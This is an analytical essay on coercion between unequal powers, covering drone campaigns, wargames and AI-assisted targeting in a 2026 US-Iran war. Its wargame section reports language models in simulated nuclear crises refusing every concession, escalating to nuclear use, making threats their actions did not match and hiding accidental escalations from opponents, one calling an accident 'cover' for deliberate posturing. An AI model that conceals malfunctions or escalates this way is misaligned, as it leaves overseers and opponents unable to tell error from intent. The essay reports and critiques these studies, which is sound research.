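When threats fail and war follows, the stronger side usually wins, but its success rate has declined over time, according to Ivan Arreguín-Toft's study of unequal wars since 1800, *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005). He attributes much of the variation to how the two sides fight. A strong army does well against an opponent that meets it in open battle, but much worse against one that fights as guerrillas.

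Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson's *Rage Against the Machines* (2009) links a similar decline to mechanization. Governments were good at defeating insurgents in the nineteenth century but much less so after the First World War, as their armies came to rely on vehicles. Soldiers who moved on foot and lived off the surrounding country had to deal with local people every day and got to know them. Soldiers who travel in vehicles and bring their own supplies learn less about local people, so they find it harder to tell insurgents from everyone else.

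Over the same period, nationalism spread, empires lost legitimacy, and insurgents found foreign governments willing to arm them. Mechanisation is hard to separate from these changes, and a correlation across two centuries cannot establish its effect. The mechanism is plausible, though, and it applies directly to machines with no crew. An army that sends ground robots into a town loses fewer soldiers but also has fewer people there who might hear useful information.

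### Armed drones against insurgents

Drones with good cameras might solve this problem, since they can watch a house for days before anyone fires. The longest test before the recent wars was the American campaign in Pakistan, in which people flew the drones and chose the targets. The campaign grew from 36 strikes in 2008 to 122 in 2010. *Is Technology the Answer?* (Walsh 2018) reviews the evidence from it.

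The drone strikes seem to have been precise by the standards of war. Using Pakistani press reports up to 2011, Plaw and Fricker estimated that drones killed about 26 militants for each confirmed civilian death. Adding international reports lowered the estimate to 19. Both ratios were higher than those they found for nearby Pakistani army operations and for Israeli targeted killings. The ratios are rough because reporters could seldom verify who had died.

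Drone strikes that killed militants tended to precede more terrorist attacks in Pakistan, especially on poorly protected targets in large cities far from the tribal areas where the drones operated. Strikes that killed civilians showed no such pattern, which counts against the common argument that drones fail because they enrage bystanders.

Walsh suggests that the militants were trying to coerce Pakistan's government in return, which was helping the United States select targets. Most of them could not reach the United States, but they could retaliate against its weaker partner by hurting Pakistan, and they had some hope of frightening the government into ending its help. The pattern has other possible explanations. For example, the United States may have struck most often when militants were already preparing attacks.

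It was also hard to tell militant groups apart through a drone's camera. The United States wanted to hit groups that fought in Afghanistan and spare those that the Pakistani military favoured, but members of both dressed alike and lived in the same places. Militants in the groups it meant to spare could not count on being safe, so they had less reason to keep away from the groups it was targeting. In late 2006, a strike aimed at al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri killed members of a local group instead. Walsh cites regional experts who say that attacks like this helped unite rival factions as the Pakistani Taliban.

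This is a practical example of the assurance problem. The threat was believable, and the attackers may have meant to spare those who stayed out of the fight, but they could not reliably tell who had. Better software might identify a face or a vehicle more often, but working out which of several overlapping organisations a man belongs to usually depends on informants, who may have their own reasons to name him.

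Research on killing leaders is more favourable to precision. Two studies in Walsh's review found that killing leaders weakens insurgencies or shortens the lives of terrorist groups. Another found that it mainly breaks small, young and non-religious groups, while large, old ones have succession plans. Walsh also mentions a captured al-Qaeda document from Mali that recommends avoiding drones, for example by moving often, hiding under thick trees and sending out decoy signals. The campaigns against all of these groups went on for years, which gave them time to adapt.

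### Drones in the hands of the weaker side

Cheap drones have also given the weaker side a way to strike back. *The Coercive Logic of Militant Drone Use* (Doctor and Walsh, 2021) examines how far this has changed civil wars, using three groups as cases: Islamic State, the Lebanese movement Hezbollah, and the Houthis, who control much of Yemen.

Islamic State used small drones mostly as battlefield weapons. One analyst counted 208 of its drone attacks in Iraq and Syria in 2017, over half of them in the main urban battles and less than 5 percent against infrastructure. The attacks disrupted advancing troops, and the American special operations commander called such drones his most daunting problem of 2016, but Islamic State lost the cities it was defending. Hezbollah, despite having the oldest drone programme of any militant group, had used armed drones mainly against rival militants rather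 than Israel.

The Houthis came closest to coercion. Between April 2018 and October 2019 they carried out 115 drone attacks. Of the 89 with a known target, 62 struck civilian airports or important infrastructure and 27 struck military bases or troops. By contrast, 45 of their ballistic missile attacks were against military targets and 20 were against civilian ones. Doctor and Walsh infer that the Houthis saved missiles for places with good air defences and sent drones, which are easier to shoot down, against less defended targets.

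In September 2019 the Houthis claimed an attack on Saudi oil facilities, carried out with drones that may have cost $15,000 or less each. They then warned the United Arab Emirates that they could hit dozens of targets there too. The Emirates completed its withdrawal from Yemen the following February. Doctor and Walsh think the threat probably contributed to the withdrawal, along with the fading prospect of victory. Saudi Arabia had been attacked far more often but did not withdraw, perhaps because Yemen is on its border and it had more at stake there than the Emirates did.

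Doctor and Walsh doubt that most militant groups will try for more than this. Sustained bombing of an enemy's vital targets requires bases, repair shops, intelligence staff and enough safe territory to hold them, all of which a stronger enemy can find and destroy. Deliberate attacks on civilians might also rally the public behind its government. Doctor and Walsh wrote before drones became as cheap and capable as they are in recent wars. Their reasoning also applies less well to a weak state than to a guerrilla group, because the state already has territory, factories and an air defence system.

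### Larger gaps than those in the record

The data are weakest for the largest gaps, so these cases do not show that a much larger gap would also fail to help. Sechser's comparison of military budgets treats a challenger that spends slightly more than its target the same as one that spends a hundred times more. His nuclear cases involve an enormous gap in destructive power, but a government can rarely use a nuclear weapon over a border dispute or a trade policy, and its target knows that, whereas it could use precise, inexpensive machines over almost anything. The poor record of nuclear-armed challengers is therefore a weak guide to what those machines could do.

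Goliath's curse might even stop applying when the strong side is nearly certain to win, because the weak side would then gain too little from a reputation for toughness. In the earlier example, the weak side fought because that reputation would let it keep 15 percent of the next thing in dispute. If the strong side's chance of winning rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and nothing else changes, the reputation would let the weak side keep only 5 percent. Fighting would then be worth −0.11, so the weak side should give in. It should switch from fighting to giving in when the strong side's chance of winning reaches about 0.84.

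That conclusion holds only if winning includes controlling the country afterwards, and the insurgents who defeated mechanised armies mostly did so at that later stage. Precise machines seem to differ most from earlier weapons at the start of a war, when the targets are radars, aircraft and headquarters that cannot be hidden under trees. Later, when the stronger side must work out who in a crowded town is still fighting, the experience of Pakistan is probably a better guide.

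## Wargames and simulated crises

In a wargame, players face an invented crisis and decide what to do, usually over several rounds. The crisis can include forces that no government has yet, and researchers can replay it with one detail changed. The players are usually officers or officials, but since about 2024 researchers have also used language models as players.

### People in command of machines

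*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 exploratory report from the American research institute RAND, draws on a wargame with AI and autonomous systems. The players could set how autonomously their systems acted, and they used those settings to show resolve. Giving a machine more autonomy leaves a player less room to back down, like throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken, but it works only if the opponent believes the setting is real.

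The machines' speed also led to unintended escalation. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate. If so, a side that stops fighting may be hit anyway, which raises *q*, its chance of being harmed after complying. A single game can show that a crisis could escalate this way, but not how often that would happen.

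Two other lessons from the game seem to conflict. Crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, yet replacing them with uncrewed forces may not look like a weaker commitment. Both could be true if allies mostly count the weapons on their side while an enemy considers what would happen if it killed the crew.

### Losing a drone

Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, gave teams of national security professionals a crisis in which a rival shoots down an American military aircraft. He randomly assigned each team to lose either a drone or a crewed aircraft and kept the rest of the scenario the same. None of the teams that lost a drone proposed retaliatory strikes, while every team that lost a crewed aircraft chose to retaliate, according to *The Remote Revolution*, an account of a talk he gave, from Boston University's Pardee School.

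He ran the game only a few times, so the true difference is probably less absolute. But his survey experiments on military officers supported this conclusion, and so do some real incidents. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. When Iran destroyed an American drone worth $130 million, President Trump stressed that "we had nobody in the drone".

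Lin-Greenberg expects leaders who lose a drone to be less angry and to have less reason to retaliate, whether to damage the rival's forces or to protect their own reputation. He also thinks drones make confrontations easier to start, so he expects confrontations to be more frequent but less intense.

Shooting down drones is a fairly safe way for a weaker side to resist, but it puts little pressure on the stronger side, which can send more. The stronger side's threat to bomb the weaker side's bases if it fires on a patrol is also less believable when the patrol has no crew.

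People flew these drones remotely, and human teams decided how to respond to losing them. An AI-controlled force set to return fire at once would remove the pause in which the teams chose restraint.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. The three models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, making 21 games.

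The two states were loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had 1,944 nuclear warheads and 16 army divisions, and the other had 347 warheads and 140 divisions. Since neither had an overall lead, the game is better evidence of how players use different kinds of strength than of the effects of a one-sided capability gap.

On each turn a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it would do and then chose what to actually do. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Both sides chose at the same time. Territory then shifted towards the side that had escalated further, and a large enough lead ended the game.

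By Payne's count, the models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets, in 95 percent of the games. The true figure may be slightly lower, because he also counted threats against cities as use, since they rank higher on his scale. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action, which a rule simulating accidents escalated to all-out war.

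Eight of the 30 options were concessions, the smallest of them a symbolic gesture, and no model chose any of them in 329 turns. The mildest choice any model made, returning all forces to their positions before the crisis, accounted for about 7 percent of moves.

The rules explain much of this stubbornness. Because the side that escalated further gained territory, a concession normally lost ground and brought nothing in return. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not count towards the result. In Fearon's model, the costs of war create a bargaining range, and the scoring removed most of those costs. The instructions also discouraged restraint. In one scenario, backing down would make allies defect, and in another, where Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, the side that struck first would "likely survive and dominate".

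GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had a deadline. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight games that had one. It crossed the nuclear threshold in only one of its open-ended games but in all eight with a deadline. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

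Payne suspects that training taught the model a restraint that gives way under enough pressure, although he cannot prove it from outside OpenAI. A simpler explanation for attacks on the final turn is that the game ended before the opponent could retaliate. A real government would still face its enemy's remaining warheads after attacking. The scenarios also varied with the deadlines, so the effect of the deadlines is hard to isolate.

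A very fast war could still put a real government in a similar position. If its leaders expect to lose everything within hours, they may see little to gain from holding back.

### Threats, bluffs and accidents

The models made 285 conditional threats ("if you do this, we will do that"). The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them, or 27 percent. To know whether the threats helped, we would need to compare this rate with how often opponents de-escalated without being threatened. The de-escalation also may not have been what the threat demanded.

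Nuclear strikes and the gravest nuclear threats did no better, with opponents de-escalating after 4 of 28 (14 percent), though Payne gives 18 percent elsewhere in the paper. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the conditional threats and often failed to follow through. Claude made 34 and was more willing to act, but its threats worked only slightly more often, 29 percent of the time compared with 27 percent for GPT-5.2.

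When little was at stake, Claude's announcements matched its actions 84 percent of the time. Once its actions reached the middle of the scale, where the nuclear options begin, they exceeded its announcements 70 percent of the time. Its opponents could see this pattern in the record of recent turns but did not adjust to it.

Payne also describes a game in which GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and then launched a nuclear attack. He interprets this as exploiting a reputation for restraint, but the model's announcement on that turn matched the action it chose. The approaching deadline could explain the change without any plan to deceive.

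The way the models handled accidents bears more directly on assurance. Whenever a state took a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the game would replace it with one up to three steps more severe. Only the state that had the accident knew it was one. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. Although the instructions invited the models to consider explaining, none ever told its opponent that the escalation was unintended, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. One model wrote that its accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing".

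If a government with AI-controlled weapons hides malfunctions in the same way, its target cannot tell a malfunction from a broken promise. Admitting the malfunction might not help much, because a government that attacked on purpose would also call it an accident.

### A strong ally and a weak one

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) used language models to study American pressure on Denmark to give up Greenland. The case has one clearly stronger side and includes third parties that might aid the weaker one.

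The first model is a two-player game between the United States and Denmark. If the United States applies pressure, it gets 3 if Denmark accepts and 0 if Denmark resists. If it offers a partnership instead, it gets 2 or −1 respectively. Pressure is therefore better for the United States whatever Denmark does. Under pressure, Denmark gets 1 by accepting and 0 by resisting, so it should accept. This holds only if giving in is better for Denmark than deadlock. If Denmark expected another demand to follow, accepting might be worth less than 0, in which case it should resist.

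Allies could change the outcome by punishing the coercion, but each would rather leave that burden to the others. Suppose there are ten allies. An ally that helps enforce the rule against coercion gains 3, minus an equal share of a total burden of 12. An ally that stays quiet gains 1, minus 0.2 in lost reputation for every ally that takes part. If three others enforce the rule, joining them is worth 3 − 12/4 = 0 and staying out is worth 0.4. If four others do, joining is worth 0.6 and staying out is worth 0.2. An ally should therefore join only if it expects at least four others to do so.

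Every ally can therefore support the rule without any of them enforcing it. In most disputes the strongest member can help start enforcement, but here it is the one applying the pressure. If it also punishes those who oppose it, raising the total cost to 20, an ally needs to see six others taking part before it will join. Adl and Williams interpret Denmark's commitment of 42 billion kroner (about $6 billion) to Arctic defence as an attempt to get others to join by going first.

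They then had eight models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in 3,604 games of five rounds each. Each round, every player chose one of eight actions, such as making an offer, appealing to an institution, applying economic pressure or conceding. With neutral instructions, 10.7 percent of actions were escalatory, meaning military moves, economic pressure, aggressive statements or threats to leave an alliance. When the instructions presented an American takeover as a real possibility, the figure rose to 28.6 percent.

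All eight models escalated more under the coercive framing, but the increase was about twelve times as large for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as for Claude Opus 4.7. The escalation totals combine American pressure with everyone else's reactions, so they do not show whether Denmark or Greenland was more likely to yield. A narrower result on that question is that the United States won concessions without applying any pressure in only 1.9 percent of games. The coercive framing also halved the chance of a peaceful outcome.

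Instructions that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination produced an escalation rate of 10.9 percent. Adl and Williams conclude that legal framing can offset coercive framing. But the rate under neutral instructions was almost the same, so the legal language may have had no effect. Testing their conclusion requires putting both kinds of language in the same instructions and checking whether escalation is lower than with coercive language alone.

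The evidence on enforcement is weaker than the theory. Adl and Williams expected more escalation when Russia had instructions to act as a spoiler, because its refusal to cooperate would discourage the others. Escalation was lower, at 16.1 percent with those instructions and 22.2 percent without them. They suggest that an obvious troublemaker may have led the other players to show restraint. They also found that games that opened with a military move tended to grow more hostile, which they see as a sign of the tipping point, but the same pattern would appear if some groups of models were more aggressive throughout.

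The archive of 3,615 games, which includes a few reruns, also mixes real games with runs in which a simple program stood in for the models. Adl and Williams classify only 2,185 games as real, and none of those are in Danish or Chinese, so they base their main conclusions on the 2,572 games in English. The number of decisions they analyse implies that this sample still includes 317 stand-in runs, about 12 percent. If those runs were spread evenly across the conditions, they could account for at most about 12 of the 18 points by which coercive framing raised escalation. Coercive framing probably did raise escalation, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

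### Unequal negotiators

A government can also have an advantage in negotiations if its AI is better at predicting the other side or choosing when to make a threat. This advantage affects where in the bargaining range the two sides settle, while a lead in weapons shifts the range itself.

The two kinds of advantage interact, because negotiating skill is worth most to a weak side that can still retaliate. In the earlier example, a weak side without missiles could keep at most 12 percent of the province, however well it negotiated. With missiles that could reach the strong side's ports, it could keep anything from nothing to 55 percent.

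Payne's tournament gives some idea of how much the choice of model matters, because each model commanded each state at some point. The results below exclude games in which a model played itself. The average error is the mean distance between the predicted and actual moves on a scale that runs up to 1,000.

| Model | Won–lost, no deadline | Won–lost, deadline | Average error in predicting the opponent |
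|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 97 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 149 |

Gemini, the weakest model overall, lost five of its six games against Claude. If the two were equally matched, Claude would still win at least five of six about one time in nine. Claude won all three of its open-ended games against GPT-5.2 and lost all three with a deadline, so a government could not rely on a negotiating advantage measured under one set of conditions. The scores reward escalation more than deal-making, so a model that did well here might do badly at finding terms both sides could accept.

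GPT-5.2 lost its open-ended games partly because it was predictable. It usually announced restraint and then showed it, and its opponents learned that they could take territory safely. Payne reports a similar result from an earlier tournament he helped run, in which models played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player gains by betraying a partner who cooperates. OpenAI's models kept cooperating, which was catastrophic against hostile opponents, while Google's models exploited cooperative partners.

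If a government negotiates with the help of a publicly available model, its rival may therefore be able to rehearse. The rival can run the same model thousands of times and look for offers the model accepts too readily, much as researchers trained a program to find the flaw in KataGo.

In the Greenland games, only three of the eight models ever obtained concessions peacefully when they played the United States. The most successful, DeepSeek V3.2, used a consistent five-round approach that bypassed Greenland and dealt only with Denmark. A real deal made that way might not last, because Danish law leaves any decision on independence to the Greenlanders.

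### Strategy texts and real governments

One objection to all these simulations is that the models may be repeating their training data. The literature on nuclear strategy includes Schelling, Herman Kahn's "ladder" of escalation and decades of commentary on both. A model that writes about credibility and resolve may be imitating that literature, and what it writes may have little to do with why it chose a move.

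Payne replies that some historical grounding is desirable, because a recognisable crisis lets a model draw on relevant knowledge. He also points out that the three models behaved very differently with the same instructions, and that each behaved consistently whichever state it led. He argues that models just copying the Cold War would have managed their crises carefully and stopped short of nuclear use, as the real leaders did.

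His reply shows that the instructions alone did not determine the moves. It does not rule out imitation, because the models were trained differently and may have learned different things from the same literature. That literature also contains detailed arguments for limited nuclear war, which Payne himself lists as a possible reason the models used tactical weapons so readily.

The instructions seem to have supplied some of the language. They described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, and Gemini treated unpredictability as a strategy on 29 percent of its turns, though GPT-5.2 received the same description and never did. A better test would disguise the crisis so that it no longer resembled the Cold War, and change the scoring so that a settlement could beat a victory with heavy losses. If the models still refused every concession, the rules would no longer be a good explanation for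 the refusals.

Human players are also imperfect stand-ins for governments. Heath (2023), in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, warns against reusing combat games to study deterrence or how a war might end, because political questions require different information. Combat games require figures such as missile ranges and hit rates, while games about coercion require information about what leaders value and which promises they would believe, both of which governments often conceal.

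Games are better at showing how particular players reason under particular rules than at predicting how often real leaders would act the same way. They can also reveal possibilities that planners had missed, such as a side using its autonomy settings as a signal. Payne cites an earlier comparison in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, so even the direction of a model's error may matter.

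For an AI-assisted force, though, a model's tendencies matter even if they are nothing like a leader's. Payne notes that armed forces already use AI to support decisions, and expects it to be used more in choosing targets and assessing escalation. If an adviser's software ranks every concession last, the people who approve its proposals may never seriously consider one.

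## The 2026 war with Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. American staff used software to find targets, match weapons to them and rank the options. The war is therefore the largest test so far of AI-assisted targeting by a government that also wanted political concessions. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the 38 days before a ceasefire. In early December both sides were still running blockades and had not reached a settlement.

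### What the software did and what people decided

The data company Palantir builds the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how an officer uses it. Maven puts satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one map, and image-recognition models draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. The officer selects a box, compares the aircraft or launchers that could reach it, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. In 2024 the version at U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

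Officials have confirmed this account in general terms. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as saying that Maven did the work of eight or nine older systems and proposed how to attack each target. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said AI tools helped leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". Neither official gave measurements. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

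The available figures are weak evidence about this war. In army exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting staff of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but they were not facing a real enemy. An unnamed intelligence official credited image recognition with a tenfold gain in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold gain. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, who has a product to sell, said that a system that cuts the time between finding and striking a target from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete.

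Maven's language model was Anthropic's Claude, and accounts of what it did conflict. The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) cites a Washington Post report in which three unnamed people said that Maven, with Claude inside it, helped find and rank targets in real time. The Decoder, also citing the Post, adds that the system suggested hundreds of targets with precise coordinates. Both accounts describe Maven as a whole. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) concludes that Claude did not recommend targets directly and mostly made Maven's other parts easier to use together. Several of those parts are older than any language model, which supports this view. Klare, however, writes that commanders can use the combined system to generate and rank target lists. As of 5 March, the Pentagon had not explained exactly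 how it was using Claude, according to George Washington University's *Anthropic’s Claude AI is Central to U.S. Military* (2026).

People remained in charge, at least formally. Defense One describes a process in which a commander asks for options and intelligence staff compile lists of possible targets and of places not to hit. A specialist then matches weapons to targets, a lawyer advises, and planners turn the result into orders for aircrews. Pentagon policy requires people to select every target, so this was an AI-assisted force. It is much less clear how closely anyone examined each proposal. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, fears that approval could become "a mere formality" because people tend to trust the machine's output.

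The Pentagon also wanted Anthropic to drop contract terms that restricted Claude's use in fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk but kept using Claude in the war while it looked for a replacement. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that the department had relied on a single AI supplier and could not easily switch on another model inside classified networks. At least some of the American advantage therefore depended on a contract that was breaking down during the war.

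### The pace of the strikes

American forces hit more targets on the first day than on any average day later in the campaign.

| By the end of | Total targets struck | Average per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | over 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Day 2 | over 1,250 | 250 |
| Day 13 | about 6,000 | 430 |
| Day 29 | over 11,000 | 310 |
| Day 38 | over 13,000 | 220 |

All these totals come from the US military. The first two appear in Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026) and WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*. The others are from CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026), *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) and *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). The daily averages are rough because most of the totals are minimums.

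General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the opening attack came from "months and in some cases years of deliberate planning", according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*. A staff with that much time could have prepared a long target list without fast software, though Maven may have helped to compile it. The first day is therefore not clear proof of what AI can do, though commentators often cite it as such. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but does not name the campaign it is using for comparison.

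The U.S. Department of War's *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026) provides better evidence of speed. It reports Caine's statement that 4,000 of the targets were "dynamic", meaning they appeared when aircraft were already in the air. That is nearly a third of the total, or about 105 a day. Fast planning matters most against targets that may soon move. Caine did not say how many such targets escaped, or how many the same aircraft would have hit without Maven.

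The official figures also warrant caution. CENTCOM counted more than 11,000 combat flights by 28 March, while the White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) gives just over 10,200 flights of all kinds for the entire 38 days. The two offices presumably counted differently. Aircraft also did not necessarily destroy every target they struck.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. A preliminary Pentagon investigation found that the building had once belonged to the Iranian military base next door. A fence had gone up between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016, but the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, and the school became a target.

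When Klare wrote in May, it was still unclear whether AI had contributed. Officials had told the New York Times that new technology was probably not to blame and that the cause was human error. Klare also reports that, according to CENTCOM's preliminary assessment, the school went onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Both accounts could be right, because software that relies on an outdated record will repeat the record's mistake.

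Defense One blames the school strike on speed, arguing that Maven let staff produce targets faster than they could check them. This is a real danger, but it may not explain a strike on the first day. If the school was on the list that planners had refined for months, they had time to recheck it. Checking 1,000 buildings against recent satellite images for ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, roughly a day's work for 20 people. The problem may have been that no one was assigned to recheck the targets.

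As with the drone strikes in Pakistan, precise weapons could not protect people whom the attacker had misidentified. Iranians could not tell from the ruins whether the Americans had made a mistake, and a government deciding whether compliance would keep its people safe had to allow for more such mistakes.

### What Washington and Israel demanded

Caine listed three military objectives for the American campaign, Operation Epic Fury: to destroy Iran's missiles and drones, its navy, and the factories that could replace them. These were aims for brute force because none needed Iran's agreement, and a commander could measure progress by counting the targets destroyed.

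*A security dilemma made worse* (Kelanic, 2026) lists four objectives that President Trump stated for the war. He wanted to end Iran's nuclear programme, cut its support for allied militias, destroy its missile capabilities and bring down its government. Iran's leaders could have agreed to the first two, but they could not have benefited from agreeing to the last, because it would have removed them from power.

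Ewers and Tabatabai (2026) write in *How the Iran War Confirmed, Contradicted, and Complicated U.S. Policy* that Trump's objectives also changed from week to week. After Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf, Washington had to bargain for its reopening too. Froman (2026) points out in *The Limitations of Hard Power in Iran* that the strait had been open before the war.

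In CSIS's *Iran’s Strait of Hormuz Gambit and the Limits of U.S. Military Power*, Daniel Byman explains that Israel and the United States both wanted to restrain Iran's nuclear programme, but Israel cared most about medium-range missiles and militias such as Hezbollah, while Washington put more weight on Iran's navy and on short-range missiles that threatened the Gulf states. A deal that satisfied Trump might therefore leave Israel with reasons to attack again.

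Iran's leaders had little reason to expect that compliance would protect them. The attack came while American and Iranian officials were still negotiating. According to Kelanic, Iran seemed willing to give up its most highly enriched uranium for economic relief, and the foreign minister of Oman, where the talks took place, said that peace was within reach. Nobody can know whether Iran would have signed, but its leaders saw that making concessions in negotiations had not prevented an attack. In his first term, Trump had also abandoned the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear work.

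The bombing then killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The killing showed his successors that the threat against them was real, but gave them no evidence that they would be safe if they gave in. This was an extreme case of the assurance problem, because the stronger side had openly hoped for the government's fall and its ally could spoil any deal.

Trump instead said that Iran was on a relentless quest for nuclear weapons, which would make its promises worthless. Kelanic replies that American intelligence had found in March 2025 that Iran had not decided to build a bomb, and that American air strikes three months later had already badly damaged its nuclear sites. She writes for Defense Priorities, a think tank that wants American forces to leave the Middle East, so her interpretation supports its policy, but the intelligence finding is independent of her work.

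### Closing the strait

Iran fired back on the first day at all six Gulf Arab states. Ewers and Tabatabai say American experts had expected Iran to spare countries it saw as uninvolved, especially Oman. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations said it was aiming only at American military assets. CENTCOM answered that Iranian weapons had hit airports, hotels and homes. Later attacks damaged a Qatari gas complex, refineries in Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, a desalination plant in Bahrain and three Amazon data centres.

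American and allied forces shot down much of what Iran fired. The White House counted more than 700 ballistic missiles and 1,000 drones. By 25 March Iran was launching over 90 percent fewer missiles and drones than at the start of the war, according to CENTCOM figures in *How the First 100 Hours of Operation Epic Fury Shaped the Ceasefire* (Heinrichs 2026). Strikes on launchers and stockpiles probably explain much of the drop, though Iran may also have been saving missiles for a long war.

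In the first four days of the war, American and allied forces fired more Patriot interceptors than Ukraine had received in four years. Kelanic reports that by August Iranian attacks had hit as many as 20 American installations, killed at least 18 American service members and wounded more than 600. The Pentagon put its direct costs at $37.5 billion but said the figure was incomplete.

Ewers and Tabatabai judge that the attacks on the Gulf states failed to sway Washington. Closing the strait put far more pressure on it. About 20 million barrels of oil a day normally pass through the strait, roughly a fifth of the world's supply, along with a similar share of the world's liquefied natural gas. Pipelines could carry only some of the oil, so Gulf producers cut their output, by 14.4 million barrels a day at the worst point. This was the largest supply shock in the history of the oil market, and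 the price rose above $100 a barrel.

Iran could do this even though the United States had largely sunk its navy, because it only had to frighten shipowners and crews. It hit at least 22 merchant ships in the active phase of the war. Before the war, about 135 ships passed through the strait each day, according to Okaz's *130 يوماً من الحصار الأمريكي.. هرمز يختنق وإيران تبحث عن مخرج*. Had traffic continued at that rate for 38 days, 22 hits would have meant about one for every 230 passages, though Iran might have hit more ships if there had been more to aim at. A navy would accept that risk for a vital mission, but a company carrying oil for profit may not.

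The strait also shows why counts of destroyed equipment can mislead. The White House claimed that American forces had eliminated 97 percent of Iran's naval mines, and Caine said they had sunk more than 90 percent of its regular fleet but only half of the Revolutionary Guard's small attack boats. The regular fleet's losses would matter most in a battle at sea, but Iran needed only some of its remaining boats, mines and drones to scare off tankers. Byman observes that these weapons are no match for the US Navy but still create enough risk and uncertainty to disrupt trade.

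Iran was also able to close the strait and keep selling its own oil, although earlier analysts had assumed it would have to choose. It let its own cargo and some other ships through, charged some of those ships tolls in Chinese currency, and blocked ships belonging to its opponents and their partners. Closing the strait worked much like the weak side's missiles in the bargaining model, except that most of the harm fell on oil buyers and neighbouring states.

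Retaliation by Iran's allied militias also mostly failed. Analysts had long assumed that these militias would make any attack on Iran more damaging for the attacker, but Israel had already crippled Hezbollah, and the Houthis in Yemen did not fire until a month into the war.

The government also did not collapse. Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him, and the Revolutionary Guard and other institutions kept control. Byman writes that the war strengthened the hardliners and left the leadership more chaotic. In the first round of peace talks, Pakistani mediators spent more time helping the Iranians negotiate with one another than with the Americans. Killing leaders can leave fewer people with the authority to accept a deal.

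### The ceasefire and the June memorandum

On 8 April both governments announced a two-week ceasefire, and both claimed victory. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said Iran had "begged" for it. According to The War Zone's *Questions Loom Over Iran Ceasefire* (2026), Iran's Supreme National Security Council called the war a "crushing defeat" for the enemy. The council said it accepted the ceasefire on condition that the attacks on Iran stopped.

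The United States and Iran also differed about what Iran had agreed to. In the U.S. Department of War's version, Iran had promised to work towards opening the strait and abandoning its pursuit of nuclear weapons. According to the same account, the Iranian foreign minister's statement offered negotiations, a ceasefire and two weeks of safe passage for ships. The vague terms let both sides stop shooting without settling the main dispute.

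Talks in Pakistan failed a few days later, and Trump ordered a naval blockade of Iranian ports, an older form of compellence that takes months to hurt. On 17 June Trump signed a memorandum of understanding with Iran. As Kelanic describes it, Iran would reopen the strait and resume nuclear talks, and the United States would lift the blockade, waive its sanctions on Iranian oil and release frozen Iranian assets.

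The two blockades roughly offset each other, since the war had produced both. Beyond that, Iran got sanctions relief and access to frozen money, while the United States got a return to the kind of negotiations it had broken off by attacking in February. Iran had lost its navy and its supreme leader but obtained quite good terms, at least on paper.

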